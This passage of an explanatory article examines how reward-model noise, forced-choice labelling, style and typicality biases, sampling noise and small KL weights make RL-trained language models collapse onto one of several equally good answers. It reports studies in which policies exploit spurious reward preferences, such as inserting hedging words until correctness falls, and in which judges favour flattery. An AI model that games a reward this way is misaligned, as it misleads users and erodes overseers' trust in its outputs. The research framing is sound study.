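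The exact figures depend on the scoring method. Malik and colleagues give ArmoRM 66.3 on Ties, but the accuracy and margin in the table combine to 49.4. Viswanathan and colleagues also treat all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad. This lowers a reward model's specificity when it sensibly scores a near miss above nonsense, so the table may overstate the problem.

The tolerance has the opposite effect, because a tenth of the score range is large when β is small. Skywork V1's Wimbledon scores span more than 20 points, so the tolerance would be more than 2 points. Two answers 2 points apart would count as tied, yet at β = 0.05 their odds in the target distribution would be e^40 to 1. β itself is a better tolerance for predicting what a policy will do, since a gap of that size changes the odds by a factor of only 2.7.

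### Labellers who have to choose

Some of these gaps may begin with the people who compare the answers. Conventional preference datasets record a winner for every pair, even when the labeller saw no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the effect on the fitted scores. They start from a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, by Rao and Kupper, in which

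P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + θ · exp(r(b))).

The parameter θ is at least 1, and the probability of a tie is 1 minus the probabilities that a is preferred and that b is preferred. With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With θ = 3, people who compare two equally good answers call a tie half the time and choose each answer a quarter of the time.

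Now take away the tie option, and suppose that labellers who would have called a tie pick a winner at random. Each answer receives half of the ties. If the true reward gap is Δ, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data will estimate it as

Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) · exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · exp(−Δ))].

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so forced choice makes real differences look smaller. With θ = 3, a true gap of 1 is measured as 0.77, and a true gap of 0.1 as about 0.075. Liu and colleagues call this a bias in measured preference strength. It matters for near-ties because errors can more easily outweigh weaker real gaps.

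For an exact tie, Δ and the added term are both zero, so two equal answers would get equal scores if there were enough random forced choices between them. In practice there are far too few. After n forced votes, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 votes. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 1,600 votes, and reducing it to 0.001 takes four million. With a single vote, the training loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the winner's score rises.

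A neural network learns patterns across many prompts rather than fitting each pair separately. This averages out much of the randomness, but some remains. Liu and colleagues cite a prompt from one of Anthropic's datasets in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the average gap between their scores was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.22 gives odds of about 80 to 1.

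### Gaps that no comparison determines

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gaps between compared answers. Suppose a dataset compares Djokovic only with Sock, and Farah only with Hingis. Adding 10 to the scores of both Djokovic and Sock changes neither gap, so the loss stays the same. The data therefore don't show whether Djokovic should score above Farah, and their relative scores depend on what the network learned from other prompts.

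The same is true of any two groups of answers that aren't linked by a chain of comparisons. A language model can write far more answers than labellers can compare, so most pairs of good answers have no such chain between them.

Comparing two answers through a third can also mislead. If Djokovic beats a wrong answer in 99% of votes, and Farah beats the same wrong answer in only 95% because some labellers don't follow doubles, the Bradley-Terry model puts Djokovic 1.65 points above Farah. This gap arises because Djokovic was easier to recognise as correct, although no labeller judged him the better answer. His fame may account for part of his lead in the Wimbledon scores.

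### Small preferences for style

The reassuring result for exact ties assumes that undecided labellers choose at random. But they may choose the answer that looks tidier or more expert. These habits create small correlations between appearance and preference in the data, which a reward model can learn and apply to every prompt.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for these correlations in 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train a family of Skywork reward models. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. A reward model that turned the jargon figure directly into a score would add log(54.4/45.6), or 0.176, to every answer with jargon. At β = 0.05, this makes an answer with jargon 34 times as likely as an otherwise equal answer without it. The same calculation for lists gives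 a factor of about 370,000.

Some of these preferences may be justified, since answers with lists may also be better organised. To isolate style, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature. They tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They paired rewrites only with other rewrites, so that traces of the rewriting would not favour either answer. Three people judged each pair.

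Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in about 39% of cases. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list structure, because people liked the lists too. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models amplify slight imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences.

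Some of the conflicts are near-ties. Participants could answer that they saw no difference, which the conflict rate counts as not favouring the rewritten version. If the reward model scored that version higher, the pair counts as a conflict even though people were indifferent. In other pairs, people clearly preferred the plainer answer, so the reward model was wrong about a real difference in quality.

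Language models that act as judges showed a similar pattern. People chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. People's even split across a hundred questions means they had no general preference for flattery that could justify the judges' choices, though it doesn't prove that each pair was tied.

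### Rewording

Two versions of an answer that mean the same thing are a clear case of equal quality. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the prompts and answers in RewardBench, all meant to preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. In one example, "Dolphin and shark" became "Shark and dolphin".

The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model fell from 91% to 75% when a language model paraphrased the prompt and both answers. The accuracy of InternLM2-20B, a larger reward model, fell from 88% to 80%. A paraphrase can reverse a ranking only if it changes the score gap between the good and the bad answer by more than the original gap, so in those cases wording affected the score more than quality did.

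Formatting had a similar effect in mathematics. In the original benchmark, every correct solution had its final result in a box and every wrong solution had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut the Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, so its scores had depended partly on the format.

Accuracy understates how much the scores change. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations left most rankings intact but changed the scores drastically, and they warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so their meaning may not be identical to the originals, although they looked reasonable in small manual checks.

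Because the score depends on wording, a small β can narrow the choice of words as well as the choice of theme.

### Typicality bias

People also tend to like familiar, predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse. They connect it to findings in psychology such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply by encountering them often.

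Their model measures how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a language model that has had no preference training. They treat this model as the reference model and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y),

leaving out a term that is constant for each prompt. The weight α is positive if people favour typical text at equal quality. In the target distribution, the second term becomes the factor exp(α · log π_ref(y)/β), which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The target already contains π_ref(y) once, so

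π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

If two answers have equal true reward, the last factor cancels, so their odds in the target distribution equal their odds under the reference model raised to the power 1 + α/β.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and tests whether the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α is 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplies the log-probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In a larger set of 28,283 pairs, with a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates are 0.46 and 0.49.

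If the reference model answers the rainbow question with "red" 60% of the time and "violet" 40% of the time, then with α = 0.57 the reward gap between the two words is 0.57 · log(60/40), or 0.23. The table shows the result.

| KL weight β | Exponent 1 + α/β | Odds of "red" over "violet" | Share of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 153 to 1 | 99.3% |
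| 0.01 | 58 | 16 billion to 1 | almost 100% |

Without typicality bias, "red" would keep its 60% at every β.

For longer answers, this calculation exaggerates the effect. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the exponent applies to the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of T tokens each, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent consistent with their measurement is 1 + α/(βT). Suppose two equally good jokes have 20 tokens each, and the reference model gives one of them 7.4 times as often as the other. At β = 0.05, the corrected exponent is 1.57 and the odds rise to 23 to 1. The uncorrected exponent, 12.4, would give about 60 billion to 1. At β = 0.001, however, even the corrected exponent is 29.5, and the trained model almost never gives the less typical joke.

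It is also uncertain how much of α is bias. The pairs matched on correctness could still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be more probable under a language model. As a further check, the researchers tested five models not trained on preferences, using four preference datasets. The more probable answer was the preferred one in 52% to 62% of pairs. These pairs were not matched on quality, so the result is consistent with both a bias toward familiar text and a tendency for good answers to be more probable.

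Whatever its size, typicality bias always favours the answers the reference model already gives most often, whereas random errors favour different kinds of answer from one prompt to the next. With an unbiased reward, reducing β weakens the reference model's influence and can help an unusual answer that people prefer. But when the reward has typicality bias and the answers are otherwise tied, reducing β raises the exponent on the reference model's probabilities, so its most likely answer gains even more.

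More data would not remove the effect either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, because the bias is in the preferences themselves. More votes reduce the randomness of a forced choice, but if the voters all tend to prefer familiar answers, the extra votes only measure that preference more precisely.

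## Which noise does training learn, and how far does it go?

The scoring errors described so far are fixed noise. A finished reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so an undeserved lead of 0.1 favours the same answer at every update and shifts the target distribution.

Resampled noise takes a new random value each time an answer is scored. A language model judge may give the same essay 7 out of 10 on one reading and 8 on the next. Sampling noise arises even when every score is accurate, because each update uses only a few answers. If two answers are equally likely, a sample of eight may contain five copies of one and three of the other.

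A single scoring of answer y can be written as

r = q(y) + e(y) + ξ,

where q is true quality, e is fixed noise and ξ is resampled noise with mean zero. The objective J depends on the expected reward, to which ξ adds nothing. The target distribution therefore depends only on q and e, however large ξ may be. A single update can go badly wrong because of ξ, but these errors tend to cancel over many updates. If ξ has a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 2,500 scorings has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

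Fixed noise can have a random origin. When labellers have to choose between tied answers, they may choose at random, but training then stores the result in the reward model's weights. The ten reward models disagreed at random about the running question, yet each model's gap would stay the same at every policy update. If a judge's scores vary, averaging many scores for each answer reveals the fixed part of the noise. If two equally good essays average 7.5 and 7.4, the 0.1 difference is fixed noise.

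Training can learn fixed noise only if the same error recurs. The answer "Novak Djokovic" can come up thousands of times in a run, but a particular 500-word essay will almost never appear twice, so an error specific to that essay acts much like resampled noise. The policy is more likely to learn errors that many essays share, such as a bonus for lists or jargon.

### Random errors in a checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested resampled errors in *Rate or Fate?*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They checked each program with unit tests and flipped some verdicts at random, independently for each sampled program. They summarise this noisy checker by Youden's index, the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. The index is 1 for a perfect checker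 and 0 for one that guesses.

Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 updates with a perfect checker, it solved 20.8%. With an index of 0.7, it solved 18.6%. With an index of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when the checker only rejected correct programs by mistake, and 14.6% when it only accepted wrong ones by mistake. With an index of 0, the model barely improved, to 13.4%, and with −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

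Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its eventual result, as long as the index is positive. Their mathematical model supports this, but their experiments were too short to show the noisy runs catching up, and they leave the final outcome open.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that random flips make training converge to a strictly lower accuracy. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two differ because *Noise-corrected GRPO* includes a KL penalty. Random flips shrink the expected reward gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to the value of Youden's index. Without a penalty, any positive gap is enough for training to converge to the right answer eventually. With one, the target odds of a right answer over a wrong one are the reference odds multiplied by exp(index/β), where a perfect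 checker would give exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 and an index of 0.3, the factor is 20, compared with 22,000 for a perfect checker. If the reference model is right half the time, the target distribution is 95% accurate instead of 99.995%.

Random flips therefore act like a larger β. They also change the expected reward of all correct answers equally, so they don't shift the policy toward any particular correct answer.

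El Mansouri and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics. It reached 74.3% accuracy with clean rewards. Accuracy fell to 69.4% when they accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, and to 48.4% when those rates were 40% and 50%. Their correction, which subtracts the false-acceptance rate from each reward and divides the result by Youden's index, raised accuracy to 71.2% at the lower error rates and 56.3% at the higher ones.

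They then replaced the artificial flips with real reward models, whose scores they turned into pass or fail verdicts. One, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected about 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. The correction raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2%. The reward model repeats its errors, rejecting the same correct answer every time it appears.

In that test, the algorithm compared each reward with the average of its group, so the constant that the correction subtracts cancels out. The correction then only multiplies every reward gap by 1/0.588, or about 1.7. This restores the average strength of the signal without identifying the answers that the reward model misjudged. It changes the target distribution just as dividing β by 1.7 would, so it also enlarges any fixed preference between equally good answers.

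The conclusion that noise changes only the rate of learning doesn't apply to fixed errors. If a checker always rejects programs that use a particular valid method, longer training makes that method rarer, even if the checker is right about nearly everything else.

### Noise added on purpose

Resampled noise can even speed up training. In *ReDit* (2025), Wei, Yu and colleagues added a new random number with mean zero to the reward for each sampled answer, working mainly with rule-based rewards that take only a few values. About 1,000 updates with this noise matched or beat 9,000 without it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the noise scored 90.8% on grade-school mathematics and 52.6% on a harder set of problems, compared with 89.1% and 48.0% without it.

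The likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all have the same reward. Every answer is then exactly average, so the reward part of the update is zero. The noise breaks the tie and produces an update. The noise has zero effect on average, but it may help the model explore.

This method may reduce the variety of the model's solutions. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Their rewards then differ only by the added noise, and GRPO divides those differences by their own standard deviation, so noise of any size produces a full-sized push toward some correct answers and away from others. These pushes go in random directions, and we can't tell from accuracy whether they eventually leave the model with fewer solutions.

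Wei and colleagues also added noise to the continuous scores of a learned reward model. The noise had no discernible effect on training speed or final performance, as expected if resampled noise does not change the target distribution. These scores already differ within nearly every group, so there are almost no ties for the noise to break.

### Collapse between exactly tied answers

Although the target distribution keeps the reference ratio between exactly tied answers, sampling noise can make one of them disappear during training.

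Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* with a policy small enough to compute exactly. It chooses among 20 outputs. Three are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Each output has its own logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the output's probability. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

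When the three correct outputs started equally likely, the policy collapsed towards one of them in all five runs. It collapsed towards the first output in three runs and towards each of the other two in one run. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the collapse.

For example, suppose a group of eight samples contains correct output a four times, correct output b twice, correct output c once and a wrong output once. The average reward is 7/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct sample has an advantage of (1 − 7/8)/0.33, or about 0.38. Each time a correct output appears, GRPO adds this advantage, times the step size, to the output's logit. Output a therefore gains twice as much as b and four times as much as c, although all three have the same reward. This makes a more likely to appear in the next group,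 where it tends to gain more again.

Some imbalance among the correct outputs is almost inevitable. If a group contains nine correct samples and the three correct outputs are equally likely, each output appears exactly three times in only 8.5% of such groups. With eight correct samples, equal counts are impossible.

Once an output becomes rare, it seldom gets a chance to recover. An output with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 0.8% of groups of eight samples. In the other groups, its logit stays the same while the logits of other correct outputs rise, so its probability keeps falling.

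Lochab and colleagues also started some runs with probability split unevenly among the three correct outputs. When the outputs began with 41%, 32% and 27% of the correct probability, the one that started with the most also ended with the most in all five runs. The same happened when they began with 57%, 29% and 14%. At the end, the correct outputs were as spread out as about 1.4 equally likely outputs in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

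These starting shares matter because ordinary gradients amplify a lead even without sampling noise. Rad and colleagues derive a rule for GRPO in the limit of very large groups. A correct answer's share of the correct probability grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, and shrinks if it is below that sum. With shares of 41%, 32% and 27%, the sum is 0.34, so only the first answer's share grows. With three equal shares, the sum is exactly one third, so nothing changes until sampling noise puts one answer ahead. The gradient then enlarges that lead, so the noise determines which answer wins.

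### Does a KL penalty prevent this collapse?

The penalty in the target distribution pulls the policy back towards the reference ratio, and the runs without a penalty lacked that pull. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) includes a penalty in some of its experiments. Its simulated policy chooses among 300 complete responses. Every correct response earns a reward of 1, and two separate sets of correct responses represent two ways of solving a problem.

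In one experiment, each of the two sets contained 20 responses and so started with about 48% of the probability. The researchers trained the policy 50 times at each group size (8, 16 and 32). The two sets' probabilities diverged at every size, generally more with smaller groups. With infinitely large groups, they would have stayed equal.

To test recovery, Li and colleagues kept 20 responses in one set and put 20, 10 or 5 in the other. They did 900 runs in total, using KL weights of 0.01 and 0.05 and the same three group sizes. They counted a set as under-sampled once a group would contain, on average, fewer than one response from it. For groups of eight, this happens when the set's probability is below 12.5%.

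In 832 of the 900 runs, one set became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only about 22 of those runs (2.6%) recovered within the next 200 updates. In the typical run, that set's probability soon fell almost to zero.

All of this happened because training moved the policies away from the target distribution. Under that distribution, even a set of five responses would keep a fifth of the probability, enough to appear an average of 1.6 times in a group of eight.

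The form of the KL penalty helps to explain why it failed to bring them back. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient of the penalty with respect to that logit is

β · π(y) · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The logarithm grows in size as an answer becomes rarer, but the factor π(y) shrinks much faster. For an answer that began at 10% probability, the pull is about fifty times weaker at 0.01% than at 5%. When trainers estimate the penalty from sampled answers, as they usually do for language models, an answer that is never sampled contributes nothing to the estimate.

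The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of collapse on any one prompt. They apply hundreds of updates to the same prompt, whereas Rad and colleagues' training run used each programming problem only twice. Language models also share their weights across answers, so an update that favours one solution may make similar ones more likely too. But the weights are also shared across prompts, so an update that happens to favour algebraic solutions on one problem may make them more likely on the next, and their lead can grow over the whole training set.

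Sampling noise is therefore another possible explanation when a trained model settles on one of several equally good answers for no apparent reason. Repeating the run with the same reward model and a new random seed can help distinguish it from fixed noise in the reward model. Fixed noise should favour the same answer each time, while sampling noise can produce a different winner, as it did when Lochab and colleagues started with equally likely answers. The test is less useful when the reference model already favours one answer, because that answer may win every time with either kind of noise.

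### How quickly a small gap takes effect

Fixed noise doesn't take full effect at once. An idealised method called mirror descent allows an exact calculation of its growth. At each step, mirror descent chooses the policy that maximises

J(π) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t),

where π_t is the current policy and η is the step size. The extra term keeps each step short. Setting the derivative for each answer to a common constant, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

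(1 + ηβ) · log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + ηβ · log π_ref(y) + η · r(y) + constant.

Subtracting this equation for answer b from the one for answer a removes the constant. Let D_t be the log-odds of a over b after t steps, minus their log-odds in the reference model. Then

D_{t+1} = (D_t + η · gap) / (1 + ηβ).

The value that no longer changes is gap/β, the same amount that the target distribution adds. Each step divides the remaining distance to it by 1 + ηβ. Training starts at the reference model, where D is zero, so

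D_t = (gap/β) · (1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−t)).

*Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the same kind of steady convergence for many kinds of penalty, even when the steps are only approximately correct.

The table applies the formula to a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.01 and η = 0.1, for two answers that start equally likely. Its last column gives the KL weight whose target distribution has the same odds.

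| Steps | Added log-odds | Odds for the higher-scoring answer | Equivalent KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 555 to 1 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 9.9 | 20,600 to 1 | 0.0101 |
| no limit | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.01 |

Stopping early therefore acts like a larger β. The same larger β applies to every pair of answers, because the factor that depends on t is the same for every gap. After 100 steps, the gap of 0.1 has produced odds of only 2.6 to 1, while a gap of 1 would have produced odds of about 13,500 to 1. If small gaps are mostly noise and large gaps mostly reflect quality, a short run captures much of the benefit of training and avoids much of the damage from noise.

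The nominal β has little effect early in training. With β = 0.001, the odds after 100 steps would be 2.7 to 1, almost the same as with β = 0.01, although the final odds would be e^100 to 1. Approaching the final odds takes roughly 1/(ηβ) steps, which is 1,000 for the table's β of 0.01 and 10,000 for β = 0.001.

Without a KL penalty, the formula reduces to D_t = η · t · gap. The policy after t steps is the target distribution for a KL weight of 1/(ηt). Training with β = 0 therefore still has an effective penalty, set by the number and size of the steps. In this example, 1,000 steps without a penalty correspond to β = 0.01.

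When answers tie exactly, the gap is zero, so D_t stays at zero. Mirror descent with exact expected rewards therefore never collapses onto one of the tied answers, unlike the simulations with sampled groups.

### How ordinary training differs

PPO and GRPO adjust a network's weights and don't take mirror-descent steps. Even for a simple policy with one logit per answer, the ordinary gradient behaves differently. If the higher-scoring of two answers has probability p, an ordinary gradient step without a KL penalty changes the log-odds by

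2p(1 − p) · η · gap.

At p = 99% this is about 25 times smaller than at p = 50%. With a gap of 0.1 and η = 0.1, the odds after 1,000 steps are about 15 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 for mirror descent without a penalty. After 5,000 steps they are about 91 to 1. The lower-scoring answer still becomes uncommon, but a run of realistic length does not reach the extreme odds of the target distribution.

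Small gaps also slow the start of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. For each prompt, the reward variance is the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the policy, which equals half the average squared gap between two such answers. If every gap became ten times smaller, V would fall a hundredfold and the limit would rise by a factor of 4.6.

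Their experiments show the effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used ArmoRM as the true reward, then made a second version that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps between scores. This version ranked every pair correctly, but training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models that had larger gaps. Across the six reward models they compared, including this one, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass through the data.

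This protects near-ties to some extent, but the theorem doesn't rule out collapse between them. It concerns how long a given rise in reward takes, and when two answers' rewards differ by 0.1, going from an even split to always giving the better one raises the expected reward by only 0.05. Training on prompts with larger gaps also keeps changing the shared weights, which can affect how the model chooses between near-tied answers to other prompts. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which removes the protection that small gaps would otherwise give.

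Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO fell short of the reward limit at every KL divergence they tested, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, although they had searched widely for good training settings and used the best runs. A policy below the limit has earned less reward than it could have for the distance it has moved from the reference model, but it may still have moved far, so the gap isn't evidence of another safeguard.

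Drift between tied answers would produce this pattern. If a policy started with six equally good and equally scored answers and collapsed onto one, its KL divergence would rise by 1.79 nats without a gain in reward. The experiments don't show how much of the shortfall comes from such drift, and poor optimisation could have many other causes. But the results do mean that a policy can lose variety without reaching the target distribution.

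Best-of-N sampling, which requires no training, came much closer to the limit. It draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found it near the optimum for values of N up to 10,000. It has no training run that could end too early, and it picks the highest score however small the gap. If two answers are equally likely and one scores higher by any margin, drawing ten samples selects the higher-scoring answer 1,023 times out of 1,024.

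## Has this been seen in trained language models?

Only parts of this effect have been seen in trained language models. Researchers have found equally accurate reward models that disagree about the best answer, and policies that amplify a preference unrelated to correctness. OpenAI has described a similar amplification in ChatGPT. But no published experiment appears to have traced how a small scoring error turns a near-tie into a near-certain answer.

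### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

In best-of-N sampling, the reward model alone determines which sampled answer is chosen, which makes it a simple test. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used it in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) to compare reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. The seed set each copy's initial weights and its sample of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

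The table shows results for summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. The last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16.

| Task and reward-model size | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Same pick, different pretraining seeds | Same pick, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 45% | 70% |
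| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 40% | 57% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 41% | 62% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 41% | 58% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 44% | 55% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, even though their accuracy varied by less than a percentage point. A developer choosing by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one to another. Larger reward models were more accurate but didn't agree with each other more often.

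Disagreement is likely at the top of a large sample because the best answers tend to have similar scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best and second-best of 16 differ by only 0.48. An error too small to affect most comparisons can therefore change which answer ranks first.

The scores suggest that the answers picked by different reward models were usually all good. On summaries, a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave a random answer 0.67 on average and its own pick 2.45. Reward models with different pretraining gave that pick 2.02, so about three quarters of the gain over a random answer remained. But they scored their own picks 0.43 higher. That average includes the 40% of cases where two such models picked the same answer and there was no gap. When their picks differed, the gap averaged about 0.71.

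At β = 0.1, the middle value in the summary experiments, a reward gap of 0.71 gives odds of about 1,200 to 1 between answers that start equally likely. Two policies that reached their target distributions could therefore favour different good summaries, each giving its own almost every time. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not ask people whether the rival summaries were equally good, so sometimes one reward model's preference may have been correct.

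They also trained policies on the summary task with PPO. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five answers per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most at low β and between reward models with different pretraining. They attribute this to the policy moving away from the kind of text in the comparison data, which makes the scores less reliable. Agreement may also have fallen because training removes bad answers. The remaining answers differ less in quality, so errors of the same size change the ranking more often.

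Three of the five dialogue policies, each trained with a different reward model, came to write about half of their answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the comparison data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers, so the data showed no overall preference for lists. The reward model's seed may have determined which policies came to write so many lists, but without repeated runs on each reward model, sampling noise in the policy's own training could also explain the difference.

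Other habits appeared regardless of the seed. All the summary policies in this comparison wrote much longer summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Here the policies amplified a small systematic preference, whereas the lists may have come from an accident of training.

### Differences that come from the base model

Later work has traced some of this disagreement to the base model, the language model that a reward model is built from. Malik and colleagues scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family.

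In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a possible reply to questions with no single right answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

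To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed during the first third of training but no further. With another dataset, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that many. The researchers also found the same leanings in the base models' word probabilities before any preference training.

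If "Love" and "Freedom" are equally good replies, these are fixed errors of the kind that a small β magnifies. They also resemble typicality bias. A developer who builds both the policy and the reward model on Llama starts with a reference model that is already biased towards "Freedom" and then adds a reward with the same bias. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, so the claim that a policy would collapse is a prediction.

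### A planted preference for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies using a reward in which they had planted a spurious preference. They started with prompts whose instructions a program can check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the prompts, and the researchers sorted the answers by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

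Most comparisons paired a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same style and marked the correct one as preferred. The rest paired two equally correct answers and marked the hedged one as preferred. The first kind made up 90% of one dataset and 80% of another. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each dataset, then used it to train policies with GRPO, repeating each run three times.

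The policies got better at following instructions at first, then got worse with further training. Correctness fell on both the 80/20 and 90/10 mixtures. The policies also used more and more hedging words on the 80/20 mixture, but this overuse was not as obvious on the 90/10 mixture.

One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to get out of. After 32 training steps on the 80/20 reward, the policy answered that the place was a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112, the policy also used "possibly" throughout its explanation, saying for example that such a place is hard to leave "possibly due to" some cause.

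Hedging may have been able to displace correctness, even though at least 80% of the comparisons rewarded correctness, because no comparison set a correct, confident answer against an incorrect, hedged one. The data therefore showed that correctness and hedging were both good, but not how much each should count relative to the other. That was left to the reward model's weights. If they give hedging too much credit, a policy that finds hedging easier to learn than correctness can raise its reward by hedging more.

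The researchers tried two changes to the scores. The first, clipping, limited the most extreme 20% of scores. It worked well on the 90/10 mixture but very badly on the 80/20 mixture, where they suspect it removed more of the reward for correctness than of the reward for hedging. The second grouped answers whose scores were too close to separate reliably and gave each group a single whole-number reward. With grouped scores, policies hedged only a little more than before and kept their gains in correctness. On the riddle, the policy plainly named a casino at step 64 and gave the same answer at step 112.

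The success of grouping suggests that small score differences contributed to the excess, since grouping removes them. But replacing scores with whole numbers also changes the distances between the remaining rewards, which could explain some or all of that success.

The experiment also differs from an accidental near-tie, because every comparison between equally correct answers favoured hedging, which gave the reward model consistent evidence for a strong preference. Moving from 10% to 20% changed how many of these comparisons it saw but not how one-sided they were. Viswanathan and colleagues don't give the KL weight for these runs or the average score advantage of a hedged answer, and we need both to compare the result with the target distribution. All the policies also started from the same language model. The runs do show that a policy can learn a preference between equally correct answers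 and follow it far enough to damage its performance on the main task.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in its answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The models used these words in metaphors.

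The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. These made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

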